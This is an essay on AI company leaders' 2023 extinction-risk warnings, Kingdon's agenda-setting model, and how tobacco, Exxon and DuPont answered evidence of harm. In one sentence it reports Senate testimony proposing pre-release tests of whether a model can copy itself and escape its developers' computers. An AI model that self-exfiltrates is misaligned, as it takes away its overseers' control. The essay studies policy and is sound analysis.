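# When technology makers warn that their own product could be catastrophic: AI companies' warnings and government agendas

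## What AI company leaders said in 2023, and what it means to set an agenda

In the spring of 2023, the heads of several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) warned publicly that the technology could lead to human extinction, and some of them asked governments to regulate it. The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, or extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declare in a single 22-word sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, and extinction is the extreme case.

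More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the chief executives of three frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. The third, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed when the statement came out. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that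 no one in Meta's leadership had signed.

The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, told Roose that a menu of thirty measures would have diluted the message; the organisers wanted experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies to be able to sign the same text. Hendrycks also spoke of a "coming-out", since some industry leaders had previously voiced such worries only in private. In their online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without losing their standing. Meyer (2023), a Fortune columnist, was more critical, arguing in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that the lack of detail attracted the company heads, because signing a sentence with no demands promotes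 the technology's power and leaves its makers free to do as they like. Both accounts can be right, since a text without demands attracts more signatures partly because it commits each signer to less.

### The ten weeks before the statement

The spring's first prominent warning came mostly from outside the leading laboratories. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They also asked for lasting measures, including a dedicated regulator, tracking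 of large pools of computing power, outside audits and liability for harm that AI causes. OpenAI had written that "at some point, it may be important to get independent review" before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

More than a thousand people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in March, and the Institute's count has since reached 31,810. Its newsletter highlighted Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as signatories; Elon Musk also signed. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented by 29 March, when the letter made the news, and Altman later complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, notes that no pause followed. It describes the letter as a call from industry leaders, which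 is accurate for Musk, but the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not sign.

Hinton had stayed away too. He was then a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, and Meyer reports that he held back from criticising any company while he worked there. On 1 May The New York Times published an interview in which Hinton, aged 75, said he had resigned so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, a technology he had helped to invent, and that a part of him regretted his life's work. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he could not see how to prevent "bad actors from using it for bad things". *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* reports that he later added that Google had acted responsibly.

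Altman testified before a subcommittee of the United States Senate on 16 May. His requests, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), were quite specific. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as tests of whether it can copy itself and escape from its developers' computers. He suggested to Senator Jon Ossoff that the licensing threshold could be a given amount of computing power or, better, given abilities, such as helping to create novel biological agents. Smaller companies and open-source projects would mostly fall below the threshold, but critics soon objected that licences would entrench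 the few firms already ahead.

Extinction came up only indirectly. Kennedy asked the witnesses to suppose that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. Before that, the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had quoted an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, then remarked that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told them what was. Altman's second answer was that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and it did not mention extinction. So in mid-May an experienced senator took a claim about human survival for one about unemployment, a reading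 that the extinction statement ruled out two weeks later.

Altman was plainer within a week. On 22 May he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post about AI systems far more capable than any human-level AI. They wrote of "the possibility of existential risk" and thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either in a joint project that governments would set up or by agreeing to limit how much AI capability grows each year. They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect, require audits and restrict deployment. They said they would not simply stop because they expected enormous benefits. They also thought that preventing anyone from building superintelligence would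 take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway.

### Danger, regulation, pause

In spring 2023, people made three different claims: that the danger exists, that governments should regulate AI, and that development should pause. Someone could accept one without accepting the next, so "AI leaders called for action" is too broad a summary.

| Who | The danger exists | Governments should regulate | Development should pause |
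|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Yes, signed the extinction statement | Yes: licences, tests, audits | No |
| Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton | Yes, signed the extinction statement | Not in the text they signed | Not in the text they signed |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes, signed both texts | Yes, in the March letter | Yes |
| Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | Yes, in the March letter | Yes, in the March letter | Yes |
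| Gary Marcus | Yes, in the March letter | Yes: an agency, safety review before release | In part: hold back mass release |
| Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Spoke of present harms and high-risk uses | Yes, but of uses, with no new agency | No |

Bengio is the only person in the table who signed both texts. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the research institute he founded, confirms that he signed the March letter. Marcus also signed the March letter, but told the senators that he took it "spiritually, not literally".

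The middle column does not show how much the companies disagreed. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked the Senate for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Asked whether there should be an agency for AI, she said she did not think so. Altman wanted an agency that would license the models themselves. Both companies asked for regulation, but Congress could not have satisfied them with the same bill.

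Explaining his objection to the pause, Altman told the senators that OpenAI had waited more than six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, was not training a successor, and had no plans to start within the next six months. He opposed "a calendar-clock pause" because he did not know what would happen when the six months ran out, and he preferred standards that a model must pass. If his account was accurate, OpenAI already planned to do roughly what the letter asked for, at least for half a year. Altman declined the obligation and outside verification that the letter would have added. Heads of frontier companies did not ask for a slowdown until 2026.

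### How an issue reaches a government's agenda

Agenda setting is the process by which an issue gains officials' serious attention. It comes before any decision and does not guarantee one. Officials face far more problems than they have time to consider, and in 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published a model of how some of them receive attention. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon drew on an older view of organisations as "organized anarchies", in which goals are vague, time is short and people come and go.

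Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent streams: problems, proposals and politics. A bad condition becomes a problem in Kingdon's sense only when officials regard it as theirs to fix. A crisis, a sudden change in a statistic or complaints about an existing programme can persuade them that it is. Specialists work on proposals long before anyone in power asks for them. They need to, because official attention often moves on before anyone can draft a solution from scratch. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

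A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and political will coincide, making action possible. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend their time and resources trying to exploit these windows, usually by attaching a solution they already favour to the problem everyone is talking about, though most windows close before anyone succeeds.

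All three streams were present at the hearing of 16 May. Senator Josh Hawley said it could not have happened a year earlier, because the public was not yet aware of the technology. Altman and Marcus brought proposals. The politics were favourable, since senators of both parties regretted not regulating social media and did not want to repeat the mistake.

Later scholars have added to the roles Kingdon described. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes Knaggård's "problem broker", who works to get a matter recognised as a public problem and leaves the solution to others. The term fits what Hendrycks did with the extinction statement: he told Fortune he hoped it would inspire thought about policies, but he offered none. A few days earlier, Altman had acted as a policy entrepreneur. Signé also cites Khanal and colleagues, who argue that big technology companies can fill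 every role at once because they can promote one issue over another, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. If so, their choice of which problem to promote deserves as much scrutiny as their solutions.

Officials also choose which concerns to take up. Schiff, in a study that Signé summarises, found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the agenda in Congress when people discussed AI's economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics. Blumenthal's shift from human survival to jobs fits that finding, though one exchange is thin evidence.

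An issue that reaches the agenda is still far from becoming law. According to Signé, Herweg and colleagues split Kingdon's window into two. In the agenda window, a problem and a proposal come together, which gives officials something definite to consider. In the decision window, the proposal's backers try to get it adopted and must contend with the number of seats each party holds and anyone who can veto it. Øvald thinks even this overstates what the first stage achieves. On her evidence, that stage produces commitments to act but no finished proposal. The second stage also rewards different people, those who can bargain and build coalitions. Blumenthal opened the May hearing by announcing a series of hearings intended to write the rules of AI. A few minutes later, Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, warned that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down.

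Kingdon's model has weaknesses. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite it, of which only 334 set out to apply it. They also acknowledge the complaint that researchers define its terms inconsistently and seldom measure them. The model is more useful for describing what happened in 2023 than it would have been for predicting it.

### Why the warnings were puzzling

Durbin called the hearing historic. He said he could not recall when large companies had "come before us and plead with us to regulate them", and he paraphrased their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Others at the hearing gave some reason to doubt his recollection. Senator Chris Coons complained that Congress had failed to pass a privacy law even though industry had been asking for one. Montgomery told Durbin that IBM had been calling for AI rules for years.

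It is much harder to find a precedent for the reason AI executives gave for wanting rules. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* cites Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who called the extinction statement "without precedent". Litan asked when technology entrepreneurs had ever told the public that their work could wipe out the human race, and observed that they continued anyway because of competition.

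Companies usually respond to accusations against their products by denying the harm or disputing the evidence, for obvious commercial reasons. In 2023 the makers of AI, meaning the companies and scientists who develop it, volunteered a graver accusation than most of their critics were making. They kept building AI, and officials listened to their warnings. Outside advocates, who neither develop nor sell AI, had given similar warnings for years and had mostly been ridiculed. An explanation has to account for why the makers were willing to speak and why officials were willing to believe them. It also has to account for Altman's return to the Senate in May 2025, when he urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

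## How tobacco, oil and CFC companies answered evidence of harm

Cigarettes, oil and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled the contents of spray cans) were all selling well when scientists found that they did serious harm. Their makers responded in similar ways, using a strategy called manufactured doubt, which delays regulation by funding and publicising uncertainty about evidence of harm. A company learns, often from its own staff, that its product is probably dangerous. It and its competitors agree on a public position and pay for research that is likely to help them. Then they ask officials to wait for better evidence, which can delay regulation indefinitely because scientists can nearly always produce better evidence with more time.

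John W. Hill, who planned the tobacco companies' public relations campaign in 1953, thought flat denial would fail. According to TobaccoTactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, he expected the public to attribute a denial to self-interest. He advised the companies to demand more science instead and to publicise a controversy over whether anyone really knew what smoking did.

A company that is unsure whether its product is harmful may fund studies, join a trade association and ask for time in good faith. Outsiders will have trouble telling it from a company that knows about the harm. Usually only internal documents show which kind of company it was, and they tend to come out decades later. The tobacco, oil and CFC cases also differ most in what the makers privately knew.

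### Tobacco and the "open question"

Americans smoked about 49 cigarettes per person in 1900 and more than 3,000 in 1950. Lung cancer, which caused almost no known deaths at the start of the century, killed an estimated 4,000 people in 1935 and nearly three times as many a decade later. *Written Direct*, the historian Allan M. Brandt's testimony in the US government's later lawsuit against the tobacco industry, describes how evidence linking smoking to disease accumulated. In 1938 the biologist Raymond Pearl compared death rates and found that smokers had shorter life expectancies. A German study in 1939 compared lung cancer patients with people without the disease and also found a link to smoking. In Brandt's judgement, doctors, the public and the industry had enough evidence to be highly concerned by the late 1940s, though nobody had yet settled whether smoking caused lung cancer.

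At that stage the companies were still competing over health. Lucky Strike advertised that "toasting" removed irritants from its tobacco, Camel that more doctors smoked Camels than any other brand. Philip Morris promised smoking pleasure "without smoking penalties". These claims were meant to reassure smokers, but they also implied that rival brands might be harmful.

Two studies linking smoking to lung cancer ended this competition. In mid-December 1953 the heads of nearly all the major American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* reports that they feared for their industry's existence. According to Trinity College's *Fake News*, only Liggett stayed away. A planning memo from the companies' public relations firm, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), records their agreement that none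 would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than a rival's. They also agreed not to claim that filters, toasting or extra length made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what".

The campaign depended on this agreement. A company that advertised a safer cigarette would have conceded that ordinary ones were dangerous, and the others could not have kept calling the danger unproven. The executives who ran the Tobacco Institute, the industry's main lobbying body, later reminded each other that if one company followed its own interest in its advertising, "obvious vulnerability would be the result".

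John Hill, whose public relations firm advised the tobacco companies, had given up smoking in the early 1940s for his health. According to Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill distrusted advertising as a remedy because everyone knows that advertisers are self-interested. Scientists were seen as disinterested, so the companies could gain credibility by using them. Hill's firm rejected personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety as shortsighted. Its staff looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, distrusted statistical methods or favoured another cause, and listed the most vocal. These scientists were often sincere, but the firm made them much more prominent than their numbers deserved.

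On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to fund research by scientists of unimpeachable integrity. They also claimed that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, that cigarettes were not injurious, and that the question needed more research, a position they held for more than forty years. By then, according to the trial court's findings, the companies had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* quotes those findings, along with a Philip Morris executive's later statement that the strategy gave smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue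 smoking".

The promised research came from a joint committee, which the companies later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that sugar producers had founded a similar body in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired the sugar body's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. The cigarette makers were therefore using an existing method, though they spent far more on it than anyone had before, including over $600 million on the Tobacco Institute alone. Company lawyers directed some of the Council's projects and chose them to yield favourable results or witnesses for court cases. The companies then cited the findings as if independent scientists had produced them.

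When the argument turned to secondhand smoke, tobacco companies set up a new research centre and hid their connection with it. An internal British American Tobacco document described the purpose of another joint body as "throwing up a smoke screen". The European Environment Agency found that the industry's methods stayed remarkably constant from the early 1950s to the 1990s, even though the disease evidence it disputed had changed completely.

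The best-known statement of the strategy is "Doubt is our product," written in 1969 by an unnamed author at Brown & Williamson, the company behind Kool cigarettes. The author called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and the way to establish a controversy. The industry's critics have since adopted the phrase as a slogan, but they seldom mention what the memo was for. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* describes it as a plan to print defensive text inside cigarette advertisements, so the author meant "product" almost literally. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute described what he called a holding strategy of nearly twenty years, "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". His account was too favorable, because the industry had claimed in the Frank Statement that cigarettes were not injurious, and the Institute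 had denied any link between smoking and disease in its own publications.

On 14 April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. When asked, each said he believed that nicotine was not addictive. A statement about one's own belief is hard to prosecute as perjury. When the government took tobacco companies to trial a decade later, internal documents showed that the companies had studied in detail how nicotine acts on the body, accepted that it was addictive, and designed cigarettes to deliver enough of it to keep smokers addicted.

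In 1999 the US government sued the tobacco companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written mainly for organised crime. It had to prove that the companies had run a joint enterprise through a pattern of fraud, which meant showing that they had cooperated and had known their statements were false. The trial lasted nine months, with live testimony from 84 witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes, marketing to the young and secondhand smoke. She thought it absurd to suppose that chief executives and heads of research had not known the statements were false. The government failed to persuade her on one charge, that the companies had deliberately held back designs for a less hazardous cigarette. On appeal the companies challenged her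 legal reasoning but none of her findings of fact, and in 2009 the appeal judges largely upheld the ruling.

The penalty was light because an appeals court had already decided that the law did not allow the government to take the companies' past profits. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the result a largely moral victory. Philip Morris, which by then supported federal regulation of tobacco, announced that it would appeal. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, and they contested the wording and placement for years. ACS CAN, the lobbying arm of the American Cancer Society, dates the first corrections to November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement. Corrective signs went up in nearly 200,000 shops in October 2023, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*.

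Liggett missed the Plaza meeting but later joined the other cigarette makers' common front. It eventually broke with them, admitting that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, putting disclosures on its packets and helping prosecutors against the other companies. Kessler therefore imposed no injunction on it. Liggett's interests differed from Philip Morris's because it sold mainly discount cigarettes and did little conventional advertising, which left it with less of a brand to protect, and because it gained something from cooperating.

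### Exxon's forecasts

In 2015 journalists found internal documents in which Exxon's scientists had warned its managers about global warming since 1977. The documents were damning, but a critic could still ask whether the company had really known or had only one guess among many. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tried to answer that in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, published in Science in 2023, by comparing the scientists' projections with the warming that followed.

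"Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists for forecasts that gave both a temperature curve and the carbon dioxide levels it assumed. Seven internal memos and five papers, dated 1977 to 2003, contained 16 such projections. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of these, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

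Supran and his colleagues then tested each projection in two ways, using observations up to 2019. They compared the predicted warming per decade with the warming that occurred. That test is unfair to a forecaster who understood the climate but misjudged how much fuel people would burn, so they also compared warming with the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra heat that the atmosphere traps, in watts per square metre. They scaled the ratio to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

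implied climate response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. Because some graphs showed several projections from one model, the researchers also did a count that included each graph or table only once.

| How they counted | Passed on warming per decade | Passed on warming relative to forcing |
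|---|---|---|
| Each projection separately | 10 of 16 (63%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Each graph or table once | 10 of 12 (83%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

On average, Exxon's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Eighteen academic and government models from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19°C. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one less accurate than the no-warming forecast scores below zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67%. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 score between 38% and 66% on the same per-decade test.

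Sixteen projections is a small sample, and a forecast with wide error bars is more likely to be counted as accurate than one with narrow error bars. Two of the paper's authors disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. Still, the main result does not depend on small differences between models. The company's error ranges were about as wide as those of outside scientists, and they excluded the possibility that burning fossil fuels would cause no warming.

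Exxon's managers publicly emphasised uncertainty about climate change, although the company's own scientists had projected its effects. An internal memo from 1988 made this emphasis an aim. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough for "reasonable predictions". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon's own 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C. In documents from 1979 to 1985, company scientists estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on the climate. In 2004 ExxonMobil was still telling the public that scientific uncertainties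 limited any objective judgement of the human role.

Cigarette makers suppressed research and destroyed documents, whereas Exxon's scientists published in journals, where any reader could learn roughly what the company knew. The phrase "Exxon knew" tends to hide this difference. Exxon mostly relied on voters and politicians being far more likely to hear a chief executive than to read a modelling paper, which allowed the company to contribute honestly to climate science while its managers misrepresented it.

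Oil companies, like tobacco companies, made much of their public argument through joint bodies. Oil, coal, car and electricity companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, which lobbied against binding limits on emissions until it disbanded in 2002. In 1995 its technical advisers drafted a primer in which they accepted the basic science of human-caused warming and found the sceptics' alternative theories unconvincing. The Coalition removed the passage about the sceptics before circulating the primer.

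In December 1997 governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission limits for rich countries. The following April a working group at the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association in the United States, drafted a *Global Climate Science Communications Plan*. The group defined victory partly as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. To achieve this, it proposed to recruit and train five scientists who had no long record in the public debate. The New York Times obtained the draft that month, and the companies may never have carried it out as written. But its goal was the same as that of the 1969 Brown & Williamson document. Neither industry needed to persuade anyone that its product was safe, because citizens who thought the experts were still arguing would not press for a law.

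### DuPont and the ozone layer

The CFC industry started out in much the same way but eventually supported a worldwide ban on its own product. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a theory of what happens to CFCs after their release. The gases are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen. This reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Less ozone would let more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, which would harm people and wildlife.

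DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) traced, with help from DuPont officials, how the company's position changed over the next seventeen years. DuPont and other producers paid for a $3–5 million research programme by academic scientists, while DuPont's lobbyists told Congress that a delay of two or three years would be safe. The company warned that businesses connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. Its officials also promised in 1975 that DuPont would stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

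By 1975 DuPont was already doing most of what the tobacco companies had done. It had allies and a research fund, and it was asking for time. But it seems to have lacked private knowledge that the critics were right. Molina and Rowland's theory predicted ozone losses that nobody had yet measured, and the academics the industry paid were free to confirm it. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, quotes the company's chairman in July 1975 calling the theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". If the quotation is right, it fits poorly with Maxwell and Briscoe's portrait of the chairman at the time, Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who thought the chemical industry's habit of fighting every environmental law was counterproductive. Shapiro had his staff help Congress draft a law on toxic substances in 1976.

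DuPont's promise was weaker than it sounded, because the company would decide for itself what counted as credible and as significant. In 1979 it pointed out that nobody had detected ozone depletion. That was a fair description of the measurements, but scientists were forecasting slow losses over decades, so waiting for detection would mean acting only after the damage had begun.

Consumers acted before DuPont or Congress did. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and others followed. Federal agencies then proposed phasing out most aerosol uses. European governments refused to follow, so European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans. DuPont and the other American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, which left them with more factories than they needed. Inflation-adjusted CFC prices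 did not rise for more than a decade.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to restrict the remaining uses of CFCs and eventually ban them, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted a 16% loss of ozone. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC producers and the businesses that used their gases. The Alliance was lucky in its timing, because public interest had faded once CFCs disappeared from spray cans, the new Reagan administration disliked regulation, and in 1982 and 1983 the Academy cut its estimate of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped paying for research on replacement chemicals. Its chemists had found several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete while customers could still buy CFCs.

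In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted such a large or rapid loss, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process had caused it. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran standard models with up-to-date production figures. By then, demand from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the demand lost from aerosols. Steed and McFarland concluded that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario, and senior managers accepted their advice that production should not rise above its current level. In September, after the Alliance announced that it had changed its view, DuPont publicly supported international limits.

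DuPont was still far from accepting a ban. The EPA and environmental groups wanted CFCs gone within ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty or thirty. It supported the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, in which governments agreed to halve production by 2000. But it continued to say that the science justified a cap, not an immediate cut.

That position lasted six months. In the autumn of 1987, aircraft flying through the ozone hole measured chlorine compounds that tied the loss to CFCs. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% in the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. Steed and McFarland recommended ending nearly all production. Senior management agreed in less than a week, and on 24 March, thirteen years after the 1975 promise, DuPont announced that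 it would phase out CFCs entirely.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision, and its chairman at the time, Richard Heckert, recalled that the company had not hesitated "as soon as hard evidence did appear". The events of March 1988 partly support this account, since the evidence changed sharply that month and DuPont acted before any government ordered it to.

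But by then the company had already worked out what a phase-out would mean for its business. Maxwell and Briscoe place the real turning point in 1986, when managers understood that even a freeze on production would push customers towards substitutes, because growing businesses would not rely on a material that might run short. If so, the manager's testimony can be true and still reveal little, because people who had known the financial implications for two years had no need to discuss money in March 1988.

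DuPont stood to profit considerably from regulation of CFCs, which had become a cheap bulk commodity on which it earned little. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and making them required complicated engineering and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep most competitors out. No customer would choose the substitutes voluntarily, so only regulation could create a market for them. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the higher cost of the gas, because it was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance between DuPont and the environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

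Profit alone does not explain the timing, though. DuPont had known of possible substitutes since the late 1970s, and for years it responded by shelving the research rather than asking for a law. In 1986, European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret technical breakthrough, but Maxwell and Briscoe found only limited progress. DuPont officials also told them that expiring patents had not influenced the decision. The changes since 1980 were the discovery of the ozone hole and the prospect that DuPont would be regulated anyway.

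American companies had particular reason to fear domestic regulation. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to follow up its 1980 findings and won a settlement that required the agency to decide on domestic CFC production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that this gave the Reagan administration a motive to seek a treaty, because without one American companies would be the only producers barred from the market. NRDC is describing its own success, but the industry's behaviour supports this account. Steed and the Alliance's director, who had seen European rivals profit from the aerosol ban, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless companies acted first. DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol also depended on American negotiators ensuring that the treaty gave the Europeans no advantage.

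DuPont probably wanted a treaty in 1986 mainly because of the threat of rules at home, and it could accept one because of the substitutes. The science had more influence on the 1988 decision. A company with only commercial motives could have kept to the Montreal timetable, which DuPont had helped to slow, and taken its time developing new chemicals. Even so, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's vice-president for external affairs had urged colleagues to announce first so that the company would get most of the public credit.

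DuPont did not get everything it had hoped for. Electronics manufacturers, its most profitable remaining CFC customers, bought no substitute because they switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them. Congress imposed a windfall tax on CFCs in 1990 and restricted HCFCs, which also damaged ozone, though less. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with these replacement gases. It fought the limits with arguments it had used to defend CFCs in the 1970s, warning that alternatives were not ready and that the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. By the time of this fight, it was urging the government to move faster on CFCs themselves. In 1991 its executives took new Arctic measurements to the head of the EPA and asked for an earlier deadline, though for much of the 1970s the company had argued that forecasts of ozone loss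 were too uncertain to act on.

### The comparison with AI

DuPont campaigned against CFC regulation for about a decade, then helped to bring in one of the most effective environmental treaties ever signed. It changed its position late, after scientists had found damage that nobody could dismiss, when governments were preparing to act and it had another product ready to sell. This record doesn't fit a simple division between tobacco, oil and CFC companies that denied harm and AI companies that are candid about it. Nor does it fit the argument, made by some critics, that AI companies are using the tobacco strategy in reverse.

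When the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, no American law on advanced AI was about to take effect, and nobody had measured the risk of extinction as the Ozone Trends Panel had measured ozone. They were warning of a future harm, whereas DuPont at the equivalent stage had asked for two or three more years of study. Their warning is therefore harder to explain as a concession to evidence or regulators, but outsiders also had less to check it against.

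The AI companies also had no substitute for their product. OpenAI would have had little to sell if regulators had banned advanced AI, whereas a ban on CFCs would create a market for DuPont's next chemical. The licences Altman proposed would have let OpenAI keep building the technology it had warned about. DuPont took a similar position in 1987, when it supported limits on CFCs as long as it did not have to cut production immediately.

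## Why some makers warn about their own technology

A company that suspects its technology is dangerous has to decide whether to speak up, and much of that decision is commercial. Warning the public pays if

trust + recruitment + legal protection + influence over rules > lost sales + (added chance of regulation × cost of regulation)

The left side lists what a company can gain from a warning, and the right side lists what it can lose. Nobody can put reliable figures on these terms, but it is often clear which ones are large. The chance of regulation counts only to the extent that the warning increases it, so a company that expects regulation anyway loses little by endorsing it. DuPont was in roughly this position in 1986.

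A cigarette maker that warned about its product in 1953 stood to lose an enormous amount of money. Smokers who believed the warning would have smoked less or quit, so the company would have lost sales before any official acted. Sick smokers could also have used the warning in court as an admission. Warnings do sometimes protect a seller, because a customer who knew the risk has a weaker claim, and cigarette companies later defended themselves this way with the labels that Congress required. But a warning in 1953 would not have protected them against claims from people who had smoked without one in earlier decades.

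An AI company in 2023 risked much less by warning. Its leaders were warning about future models, so a customer who used ChatGPT to draft a letter had no personal reason to stop. Extinction would leave no one to sue. Regulation was a distant prospect, and the licences Altman proposed would not have stopped OpenAI. The company also had more to gain, because many of the researchers these companies wanted to hire took the danger seriously, and officials who knew little about the technology were likely to consult whoever seemed expert and candid.

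| What the maker considers | Predicts silence | Predicts a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the harm | It is already happening | It lies in the future |
| Link to sales | Victims can trace it to a product they bought | Nobody can yet trace it to any company |
| Likely rules | They would shrink the market | They would let the maker continue, or they are coming anyway |
| Staff | They do not expect the company to raise the danger | They would rather work for a company that admits the danger |
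| Who would suffer | Mainly customers | Everyone, including the maker |

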